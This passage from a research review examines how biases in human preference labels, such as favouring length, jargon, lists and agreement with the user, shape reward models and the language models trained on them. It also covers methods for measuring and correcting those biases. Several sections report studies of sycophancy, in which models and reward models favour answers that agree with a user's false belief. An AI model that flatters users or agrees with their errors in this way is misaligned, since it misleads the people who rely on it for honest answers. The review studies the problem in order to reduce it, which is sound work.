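The results also depend on which features a study measures. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the same dataset with software that detects qualities such as reasoning, compassion and personal storytelling. Reasoning and nuance were the best predictors of a high score. The odds of being the top choice were about 2.8 times as high for an answer classified with near certainty as having both qualities as for one that clearly lacked them. The analysis didn't include length,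 and long answers have more room for reasoning and for several points of view, so the two studies may partly describe the same answers.

An apparent preference can disappear when researchers isolate the feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a collection used to train several reward models. When only one response used jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list, 65.5%. The researchers then had people judge answers rewritten to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, people slightly disliked these features. The correlation with their choices was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a reward model trained on the collection. In ordinary data, jargon may come with expertise and lists with careful organization, so a reward model can learn to value the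 surface feature even if raters were responding to the quality behind it.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users when they need a correction or an honest opinion. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of it in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and fitted a model to predict people's choices from these comparisons. The model was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

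No single feature changed a response's probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. When the user's belief was false, agreeing with it therefore improved a response's chances in one way and reduced them in another.

Sharma and colleagues then tested such cases with 266 misconceptions. For each, they paired an answer that explained the user's mistake with one that agreed with the user. They made the agreeing answers unusually persuasive by generating 4,096 for each misconception and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. Five people judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions.

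These raters hadn't written the prompts, so an answer that agreed with the prompt's writer didn't flatter them. They were trying to tell which of two well-written arguments was true. Raters can therefore prefer sycophantic answers because they lack knowledge, as well as because they want approval.

Adding raters and taking a majority vote helps only when most raters choose correctly. A majority of five will choose the truthful answer 84% of the time if each rater has a 70% chance of choosing it, but only 41% of the time if each has a 45% chance.

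The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 also favored agreement, scoring the agreeing answer above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

More recent evidence suggests that people's preference for agreement is weaker and less uniform than these results might imply. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had an AI grader rate how much responses in three datasets agreed with the user. The grader also judged whether the user's claim was valid, because agreeing with a correct claim isn't sycophantic. The last three columns show how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

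| Dataset | Equally agreeable | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 39.6% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 69.8% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate. In Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare anonymous models, the preference was strongest for moral claims that deserved a challenge. It almost vanished in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, partly because the two responses in most of its pairs were equally agreeable. Among the remaining pairs, the more agreeable response won 52% of the time, compared with 59% in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena when ties were excluded.

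Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute part of the contrast to how each project collected its labels. That is plausible, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, their raters and the models that wrote the responses. The labels can also do harm where agreement is appropriate, because a reward model trained mostly on valid claims could still learn to reward agreement in general.

Users may penalize disagreement more than they reward extra flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) randomly assigned about 400 people to one of four versions of an AI assistant, which either discussed policy with them or commented on their emails. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no such instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one.

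Participants found the accurate assistant less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one and the two sycophantic ones. They didn't rate either sycophantic assistant significantly above the ordinary one. If ratings like these were used as training labels, they would favor the ordinary assistant over the more accurate one. Random assignment made the comparison between assistants fair, so the study measured this preference rather than removing it.

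### How training amplifies a small preference

A weak preference in the labels can become a strong tendency in the finished model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. They considered prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and divided the starting model's possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the error. Light training makes agreement more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

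Whether they do depends on the labels for pairs that contain one answer of each kind. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the labels exactly, agreement has the higher average reward whenever

$$\text{average of}\ \log\frac{P(\text{agreeing answer preferred})}{P(\text{correcting answer preferred})} > 0$$

The average covers all such pairs, weighted by how often the starting model would produce the answers in them.

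Light training can reduce sycophancy even when raters prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs. Suppose there are ten equally common pairs. Raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine of them and 10% of the time in the tenth, where the error is glaring. In log-odds, each of the nine contributes about 0.2 and the tenth contributes about −2.2. The average is about −0.04, so the reduction would be slight.

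Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 56% of the time in every pair, about the size of the largest effects that Sharma and colleagues found. This gives a reward gap of 0.24. If the starting model agrees with a false claim in 20% of its answers, and the penalty for drifting from that model has a strength of 0.1, training to the optimum would raise the share to about 74%. A starting share of 1% would rise to about 10%, and a share of zero would stay at zero. This example assumes that all agreeing answers have the same reward. When rewards vary, heavier training gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can raise sycophancy even if the average reward favors correction.

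Shapira and colleagues tested how common these reward gaps are by adding either a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to the model's first answer to factual questions. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the prompts.

They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less sycophantic on the others, so training doesn't always increase sycophancy. The test also doesn't show that the gaps come from human labels, because a reward model may favor a wrong answer when it can't recognize the right one.

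### Improving raters' judgment

Study design can still weaken a content bias by helping raters judge better. Suppose one answer is correct but hesitant and the other is wrong but confident. Raters who notice the error choose the correct answer, and 70% of the rest choose the confident one. If 20% of raters notice the error, the correct answer gets 44% of the votes. If better tools help 60% of raters notice it, the correct answer gets 72%.

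Without the preference for confidence, the correct answer would have gotten 60% before the better checking and 80% after it. Better checking therefore reduced the effect of the bias from 16 points to 8. It doesn't help when both answers are accurate, because raters have no error to find, and the confident answer still gets 70%.

Fact-checking tools can have this kind of effect. Jain and colleagues found that showing raters quoted evidence improved their accuracy. But even on sentences that the AI fact-checker had judged correctly, raters sometimes ignored good help, and no form of assistance made them fully accurate. A list of search results or a debate left them no more accurate on those sentences than working alone.

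Just telling raters to check facts may achieve little. The raters who marked only 2.2% of assertive answers as wrong had been told to consult Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and colleagues paid them £0.60 per pair, and the typical rater earned more than £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes to check two answers for seven kinds of error. The pathology experts relied more on AI under time pressure, which suggests that more time might help, but only if raters know what to check and have a reason to check it.

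Asking about accuracy separately from overall quality is another partial remedy. In the assertiveness study, people who had to look for specific errors gave overall scores that matched those errors more closely than other people's scores did. The questions drew their attention to problems they might otherwise have missed.

Raters' general impression of an answer still influenced their separate judgments about it. As a check on attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed an answer that a model had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. A confident tone could affect judgments of accuracy in the same way, which may be why raters left so many errors in the assertive answers unmarked.

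Asking raters to explain their choices is unlikely to expose a preference for length. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, the reasons people gave for choosing an answer were associated with how well they thought it did on the quality they cited (a standardized association of 0.55), but hardly at all with its length (less than 0.05). A rater who says they chose an answer because it was factual may have thought it factual partly because it was long.

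Experts are often stricter raters than non-experts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that online workers scored messages higher than trained experts did on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy. Equal leniency toward all messages would cancel out when a rater chooses between two responses, but extra leniency toward messages that sound warm and offer little support would bias the choice.

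*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) asked experts to reconsider their judgments of AI-written research reports when an AI rater disagreed. People with general knowledge of the field deferred to the AI significantly more often than specialists in the exact topic, who more often called the difference a matter of opinion. Recruiting specialists may therefore reduce deference without producing agreement.

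Raters can also misjudge what an AI system can do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better only if the car will drive it well. In an experiment, they shifted people's preferences by changing what those people believed about a system's abilities. Telling raters accurately what a system can do could therefore improve the labels, and exaggerating its abilities could make them worse.

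Developers can choose raters who have no stake in the user's claim. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when people label answers to their own prompts, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will mistake agreement for accuracy. They haven't tested this, but a developer could by giving the same pairs of answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to other raters chosen at random. If the prompt writers preferred the answer that agreed with the user 56% of the time and the other raters did so 50% of the time, about 1,100 independent labels from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even if the conjecture is right, raters with no stake in the claim would share some of the users' misconceptions, and Sharma and colleagues' raters sometimes chose the false answer even though the mistake wasn't theirs.

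## What can be gained by controlling which responses are compared?

"Length bias" can mean that raters favor longer answers because they are long, or that the longer answers in a dataset are also better, so raters who care only about quality choose them more often. Developers can remove this correlation between length and quality by choosing different pairs, but that won't change raters' taste for length.

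Suppose one response in every pair is more accurate, which adds 1.0 to its log-odds of winning. The table shows how often the longer response wins.

| | Longer response is more accurate in 80% of pairs | Longer response is more accurate in 50% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Length adds 0.6 to the log-odds | 74.6% | 61.7% |
| Length adds nothing | 63.9% | 50.0% |

A developer who knows only that longer responses win about 63% of the time can't tell whether the raters like length (top right) or accuracy (bottom left). If the developer selects pairs so that the longer response is more accurate in half of them, any win rate above 50% reflects a taste for length. This measures the taste but doesn't remove it, since the longer response still wins 61.7% of the time. The developer can instead adjust for accuracy afterward. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) does this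 and estimates that a response one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time.

### When longer and better go together

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) had 51 practicing lawyers judge legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three levels of quality. The lawyers picked the document with the higher intended quality in 66.9% of comparisons. But that document was the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so someone who always picked the longer document would have done far better than the lawyers.

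More labels of this kind wouldn't help, because long but mediocre documents were almost entirely missing. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats each pair of responses as a treatment that a rater receives, as in a medical trial. Separating the effects of two features requires data that includes every combination of them.

In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues kept each excellent document and had the model rewrite the weaker document paired with it. The quality instructions stayed the same, but the weaker document was now meant to be longer than the excellent one by as much as it had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs. The excellent document won 43.7% of the new comparisons, down from 70.3% of the original ones.

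Let $Q$ be the advantage from quality and $L$ the advantage from being longer. If reversing the lengths changed nothing else, then

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

By this calculation, about two-thirds of the excellent documents' original advantage (13.3 percentage points) was associated with their length, and the remaining 7.0 points with everything else. The 7.0 estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 13.2.

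Yang and colleagues do not call the 13.3 points a bias. A weaker document with more room may contain more useful analysis, and lawyers may have been right to prefer it. The lawyers had also seen the excellent documents before, which could have affected their second judgment. One detail does suggest a simple habit of choosing the longer document. In the original pairs, the better document won about as often when it was up to 337 words longer (64.0%) as when it was at least 962 words longer (65.7%). If lawyers valued the extra analysis, they should have chosen the better document more often when the difference in length was larger, unless the extra words added little.

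### Choosing pairs from what the models write

Developers can control the pairs in several ways, and each answers a different question about raters.

| Design | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | How raters choose among the responses that the models usually write | Features stay correlated if the models tend to produce them together |
| Matching | How raters choose when the responses are about equal on one feature | Labels contain almost no information about that feature |
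| Rewriting | The effect of changing one feature of a response | The rewrite may change other things too |
| Conjoint experiment | The average effect of each of several features | The average depends on which combinations the study includes |

Choosing responses at random keeps developers from adding correlations, for example by pairing long answers from a strong model with short ones from a weak model. It can't remove correlations that are already in the models' writing. If accurate answers are usually longer, they will usually be longer in a random sample too.

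When raters write their own prompts, their preferences can also be correlated with what they ask. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialized questions than other people, get more technical answers and are more likely to enjoy them. A reward model trained on those labels could learn to favor technical answers to medical questions, regardless of who asks. Assigning prompts to raters at random would prevent this.

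Researchers can control for length by selecting responses of similar length. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) compared fact-checking articles by people and by an AI model. The AI articles averaged 335 words, so the study used only human articles of 250 to 400 words, which left 167 pairs. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out any strengths that human writers show mainly in longer pieces.

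The other way to match lengths is to make the models write to a target length. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* had four models summarize 200 news articles, aiming for one-tenth of each article's length. Asking for a word count worked poorly. Between 7% and 60% of first drafts came within 10% of the target, depending on the model. A program therefore counted the words and prompted the model to revise until the summary fit, which succeeded for all but 4 of the 800 summaries.

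Before the summaries were matched for length, AI raters chose the longer one in about 74% of the comparisons they decided. Afterward, they did so in about 57%. The drop doesn't show how much the raters prefer length itself, because the longer drafts probably also covered more of the article. The remaining 57% may not reflect a preference for length either, since small differences in length may still go with differences in content. Mat ​ching length also didn't prevent signs of position bias, as all of the study's high reversal rates came from the length-matched summaries.

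A developer who wants to keep differences in length can balance the pairs instead. If the longer response is more accurate in 800 of 1,000 pairs, the developer can keep the other 200 pairs and a random 200 of the 800. This removes the correlation between length and accuracy but discards 600 pairs, and it requires a measure of accuracy that doesn't depend on length.

Balancing can also remove a preference that reward models should learn. If a user asks for a detailed travel plan, for example, a longer answer probably should score higher. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that balancing training data on length made reward models' scores less dependent on length but also less accurate overall. The failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people favored the longer response.

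### Rewriting a response

Rewriting responses gives more control than searching for existing ones because the researcher can create the missing combination of features. To find out whether raters prefer lists, a researcher can turn a paragraph into a list and have raters compare the two versions. Most of the content stays the same, so differences between models or topics don't affect the comparison.

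Length is harder to isolate because changing it may also change how much information an answer contains. A 2026 evaluation of AI raters, also titled *Judging the Judges*, therefore used two kinds of rewrite, one that padded an answer with filler and one that cut a comprehensive answer to about 40% of its length. A rater biased toward length should prefer the longer version in both cases, while one that judges quality should prefer it only when the shorter version has lost something. Claude came closest to the second pattern. It slightly disfavored the padded answers and picked the complete answer in 96% of the 25 pairs with a shortened one.

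Researchers can also have people check their rewrites. *Penalizing Length* (2025) tested whether automatic scoring of translations depends on length, and kept a pair of longer and shorter versions only if two people judged them equally good. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), graduate students compared 250 padded answers with the originals, with three students on each pair.

This kind of check works for testing software but would backfire in a study of people's taste for length. If the checkers have the same taste as the raters, they will call the longer version better, and the researchers will discard the pairs in which the taste shows. Even asking the checkers about accuracy may not avoid this, since participants in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* tended to rate longer answers as more factual. A safer check is to list the facts in each version and compare the lists.

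### Rewriting twice

AI models do most of this rewriting, and they tend to clean up more than they were asked to change. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show how much this can affect measurements of what a reward model rewards. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite a typo-filled movie review that began "It wsa great to see" so that it started with a consonant. GPT-4o did so but also fixed the typos, and the review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. A researcher who compared the two versions would attribute the whole 2-point difference to the first letter.

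Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o changed the review back to start with a vowel, which gave "It was great to see", now without typos. Its reward was also −5.6. Call the original $y$, the first rewrite $y'$ and the second rewrite $y''$, and let $R$ be the reward. Then

$$\text{single rewrite: } R(y) - R(y') = -2.0 \qquad \text{double rewrite: } R(y'') - R(y') = 0$$

The double rewrite gives the right answer because both versions have been tidied in the same way. In a larger test, the researchers added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. The first letter shouldn't affect the reward, so the correct estimate was about zero. As they added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

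The proof that the method works assumes that the side effects of rewriting are the same, on average, whether the rewrite adds or removes the feature under study. It also assumes that these side effects add to the reward separately from that feature. Typo correction easily meets the first assumption because GPT-4o fixes typos whatever the instruction.

Rewriting isolates the effect of length less reliably. Suppose GPT-4o shortens a long answer and drops a useful fact. When it lengthens the shortened answer, the fact is still missing, so the two rewrites can be compared fairly. But if GPT-4o adds a new fact whenever it lengthens an answer, the longer version will always have one more, and rewriting again won't remove that difference. The estimate then combines the effect of length with the effect of whatever GPT-4o adds.

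With that caution, the double rewrites showed much smaller effects of length in several leading reward models than simple comparisons between long and short answers had suggested. Reber and colleagues conclude that the supposed length bias of reward models may come mostly from how people measured it. They also found that removing a feature from answers that have it can have a different effect from adding it to answers that don't, so a study should report which effect it measured.

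### Varying several features at once

Political scientists use conjoint experiments to learn which of a candidate's traits, such as party, education or region, matter to voters. They invent pairs of candidates, set every trait at random and ask people to choose. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) describes the standard estimate, the average marginal component effect, which is the average change in the chance of being chosen when one trait changes and the others stay the same.

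A preference study could do the same with responses. Researchers could write each answer in 16 versions: short or long, plain or formatted, cautious or confident, and with or without a planted error. Each rater would compare two versions picked at random. If long versions win 54% of the time and short versions 46%, the average effect of length is 8 percentage points. Because the study sets length independently of accuracy, the longer answers are no more accurate than the shorter ones. Researchers can use the same labels to estimate the effects of formatting, confidence and errors, and to see how much accuracy raters would give up for a confident tone.

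The average effect of length depends on the mix of answers in the study. Suppose greater length raises an accurate answer's chance of winning by 20 percentage points but lowers an inaccurate answer's chance by 10. If half the answers are accurate, the average effect is 5 points. If 90% are accurate, it is 17. Only the mix differs between the two cases, not the raters' preferences, so researchers should choose a realistic mix or report the effect separately for accurate and inaccurate answers.

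It is also harder to change a single feature of a response than of a candidate's profile. A researcher can change the candidate's region and keep the rest of the profile the same, but telling a model to sound cautious can also make it refuse the request, as it often did in Hosking and colleagues' study of assertiveness. The experiment then estimates the effect of the instruction rather than of a cautious tone alone.

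Some features need many more labels than others, and researchers don't know in advance which ones. Stopping as soon as a result looks significant produces too many false findings, so Molitor and colleagues developed confidence intervals that remain valid however often researchers check the data. In common conjoint settings, using these intervals often reduced the planned sample by more than a quarter.

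### How a reward model can exceed its raters

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used double rewrites and found that people, on average, slightly disliked features that a reward model favored. Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 questions for each of five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote it again to tone the feature down. Three people compared each pair of rewrites. For vagueness, the researchers did this themselves because the questions were about language research. Those judgments are weaker evidence because the researchers knew the study's purpose.

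Reward models can learn to favor a feature, such as jargon, more than people do. In the training data, people had slightly favored responses with jargon. In the rewritten pairs, where jargon no longer came with extra expertise, a majority of people chose the response with jargon only 20.9% of the time, while reward models chose it 47.5% of the time.

Suppose the response with jargon is the more expert one in 70% of training pairs, and raters, who don't care about jargon, choose the more expert response 90% of the time. The response with jargon then wins 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). A reward model that can easily detect jargon but can't detect expertise will fit these labels best by adding about 0.66 (the log-odds of a 66% win rate) to the score of the response with jargon. When it compares two equally expert responses, it will score the one with jargon higher, even though the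 raters would have split evenly.

The numbers can also exaggerate the strength of a reward model's bias, because a model counts as choosing a response even if it scores that response only slightly higher. A tiny but consistent bonus for jargon would therefore produce the same result as a huge one. But this can't explain why people and the model leaned in opposite directions.

People did not dislike all five features. Reward models picked the more structured version, usually a list, 89.5% of the time, and people picked it about as often. People were split roughly evenly on flattery. The reward models chose it less often than people did, while AI raters such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who treated all five features as errors would therefore remove a preference for lists that people share.

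In pairs that varied length, people chose the longer version 33.7% of the time and reward models chose it 60.1% of the time. The rewriting instructions were only to add length, so this is evidence that people dislike padding, not that they dislike detail. The raters also often disagreed with each other. The published agreement rate implies that all three made the same choice in only 14 of the 89 length pairs with a clear majority. Even a reward model whose preferences matched people's exactly would often differ from majorities this narrow.

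### Retraining on rewritten pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues then used rewriting to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither response had a particular feature, such as jargon, and rewrote the rejected response to add it, keeping the chosen response as the winner. The new pairs taught the models that the feature doesn't make a worse answer better. The researchers made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature and trained the reward models further on them, in some cases with extra examples from Chatbot Arena.

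The average gap between how often the reward models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%. Their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The table shows the change for each feature in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | How often the models chose it | How often the models disagreed with people |
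|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Only vagueness and jargon clearly improved on both measures. Some length bias remained after the researchers retrained the models on length, jargon and vagueness together. The models chose the longer version 45.2% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. For lists and flattery, disagreement with people rose slightly, though this could be chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rise to overcorrection, since before retraining the models chose lists no more often than people did, and flattery less often.

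This method risks overcorrecting because the added feature is always in the losing response. People did not judge the new pairs, so nothing in the training data limits how heavily the model should penalize the feature. Adding the feature to both responses in some pairs, or having people label a sample of the rewritten pairs, would give the model better evidence of how large the penalty should be.

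In later work, *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automatically looks for suspicious features, writes them into rejected responses and, as a safeguard, keeps only the pairs in which the chosen response is still clearly better. This protects against wrong labels but doesn't show how much people like the feature. Developers also need to test for other biases after each correction because a model that can no longer earn a higher score through one shortcut may start using another, as *Reward Bias Substitution* warns.

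### Preferences that the candidates hide

Raters can choose only among the responses they see. If every response is secular, no label will show that some users would have preferred a religious one. Hiring more raters, or more representative ones, doesn't fix this.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among responses to everyday chatbot requests. The responses were written to contrast secular with traditional values, and self-expression with "survival" values, which emphasize physical and economic security. People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 leading models answered the same requests in English, nearly all leaned toward secular and self-expression values, a range that covered only 41% of the people surveyed.

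Researchers usually get candidates by drawing several responses from a model independently. On average, a set of four such responses included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Asking a single model to write all four responses together, so that they would "represent diverse values", raised these figures to 60% and 53%, even though the instruction didn't name any particular values.

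The change also made preferences easier to learn. An AI rater labeled responses to prompts from PRISM according to one of the four values, and Llama models were fine-tuned on those labels to express that value. With independently drawn candidates, the fine-tuned models changed little, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With candidates that one model had written to be diverse, the fine-tuned models expressed the target value better than the original model did in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. The same AI rater supplied the labels and judged the results, so the experiment tests how much the candidates matter but doesn't measure how well the models would satisfy real people.

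Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. For the first prompt in each conversation, raters saw three responses written to differ and one ordinary response. At least ten people labeled each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree about the same responses.

Responses that vary in one respect may not vary in others. In most of the Community Alignment pairs that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analyzed, the two responses agreed with the user equally, so those labels contain little information about sycophancy. Strict matching has the same drawback. If both responses in every pair are 200 words long, a reward model can't learn from the labels that people dislike a padded 2,000-word answer, and the labels won't keep the finished model from writing one. For most training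 data, it is therefore better to include both short and long responses and make sure that the longer response in a pair isn't usually the better one.

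## When should a remaining bias be modeled, and when accepted?

If 65% of raters prefer model A's answers to model B's, and A's answers are usually longer, part of A's lead may come from length. The usual correction is to estimate how much length matters and subtract it. Like the order term, it adds to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\text{log-odds(A preferred to B)} = r_A - r_B + w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots$$

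Each $d$ is a difference between the two answers, such as length or the amount of bold text, and each $w$ is the weight that raters seem to give it. Analysts estimate the scores and weights together from all the votes, then rank the models by $r$ alone, as if every $d$ were zero. Suppose A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer than B's and length has a weight of 0.25. The adjustment lowers A's lead from 0.62 to 0.37 in log-odds, which lowers its expected win rate against B from 65% to 59%.

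In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced this adjustment to the site's leaderboard as "style control". They divided the difference in length by the two answers' combined length, so that 20 extra tokens (words or parts of words) count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length had a much larger weight than headings, lists or bold text. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), a paper on a similar voting site, the adjusted ranking has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025.

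The effect of length can't be separated from the score of a single response, but a leaderboard gives one score to each model, and a model's answers vary in length, so analysts can see whether it wins more often when it writes more. This isolates a preference for length only if the model's longer answers aren't also its better ones. Li and colleagues note that explaining the steps of a reasoning problem can make an answer both longer and better, and the formula then counts the improvement as an effect of length.

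### Style control in a medical arena

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to votes from a site where clinicians ask their own medical questions and choose between two unnamed models' answers. By November 2025 the site had collected 1,571 votes on 12 models. The table shows the weight of a one-standard-deviation difference in each feature.

| Feature | Weight (log-odds) | 95% confidence interval |
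|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.63 | 0.30 to 1.01 |
| Lists | −0.40 | −0.75 to −0.05 |
| Length | 0.12 | −0.07 to 0.32 |
| Citations | 0.11 | −0.10 to 0.32 |
| Headings | 0.09 | −0.06 to 0.22 |

If two answers were otherwise equal, the one with one standard deviation more bold text would win about 65% of the time. The negative weight for lists is harder to interpret because chatbots often use lists and bold text together, and the formula divides their shared effect between them. Clinicians may not dislike lists at all.

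The adjusted ratings correlated at 0.96 with the original ones, and Wu and colleagues conclude that style doesn't significantly affect the rankings. But Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first to third, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from second to first. Flash Thinking lost 46 rating points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 50 but stayed near the bottom. Most ratings have a margin of error of 30 to 65 points, so neither ranking establishes which model is best.

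Clinicians tended to choose longer answers, with a median length of 4,386 characters for preferred answers and 3,804 for the others. Because length had no significant weight after adjustment, Wu and colleagues infer that it contributes little to perceived quality. But the confidence interval for that weight includes 0.249, the length weight that Chatbot Arena published in 2024. With so few votes, the analysis can't rule out that clinicians like length about as much as the general public does.

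Clinicians gave a reason for 153 of their votes. About a third of these reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. For questions about communicating with patients, 60% concerned clarity and presentation. A doctor who asks for a letter to a patient wants it to be easy to read, so removing the effect of formatting would remove part of what the doctor asked for. In an answer about a drug dose, a doctor who likes the formatting could miss a mistake. Wu and colleagues point out that the votes measure preference, not correctness, so clinicians may sometimes have chosen a persuasive wrong answer.

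### When the adjustment reorders the ranking

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) found much larger changes on Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. Across about 137,000 votes on 116 models, adjusting for formatting, length and language features such as vocabulary variety moved 36 models by at least ten places. On the live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on the site's own style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

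The weights depended on what else was in the formula. With only formatting features included, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 20.4% higher odds of winning. Adding length and language reduced this to 11.0%. The weight also varied with the length of the conversation. In a formatting-only analysis, bold text was associated with 30% higher odds after a single question but 7% in longer conversations. A single weight for all conversations would therefore adjust some too much and others too little. Borrowing a weight from another study is risky for the same reason. *RSI Arena* estimated the length weight at 0.17 in one stage of voting and 0.39 in the next, although the confidence intervals overlap.

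What people already believe about GPT-5.3 may make first place seem more plausible than 47th. For independent evidence, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven tests of technical ability. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven, but none of the differences was statistically clear. Each test covered only 10 to 38 of the models, and the broadest one didn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium 2508. The comparison therefore doesn't show which ranking is better.

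### How a correction can overshoot

An adjustment can also make scores worse, even when raters really do have a taste for length. Suppose an answer consists of information, *i*, and padding, *p*, which vary independently and by equal amounts. Its length is *i* + *p*. The target judgment is information alone, but raters also like length a little:

$$\text{raters' score} = i + 0.2\,(i + p) = 1.2i + 0.2p$$

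An analyst who can't measure information estimates how much the score rises with length. If *i* and *p* each have a variance of 1, the estimate is

$$\frac{\text{covariance of score and length}}{\text{variance of length}} = \frac{1.2 + 0.2}{1 + 1} = 0.7$$

The estimate is 0.7, although the taste for length is only 0.2, because longer answers also contain more information. Subtracting 0.7 × length leaves 0.5*i* − 0.5*p*, which gives information too little weight and penalizes padding, which has no weight in the target. The next table compares two answers.

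| | X: information 3, padding 2 | Y: information 2, padding 0 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target judgment | 3.0 | 2.0 | X |
| Raters' score | 4.0 | 2.4 | X |
| Raters' score − 0.7 × length | 0.5 | 1.0 | Y |
| Raters' score − 0.2 × length | 3.0 | 2.0 | X |

The raters picked the right winner before the correction. If information and padding are normally distributed, the raters' scores put about 5% of random pairs in the wrong order, and the corrected scores put 25% in the wrong order. The corrected scores would still pass a common check, because they don't correlate with length.

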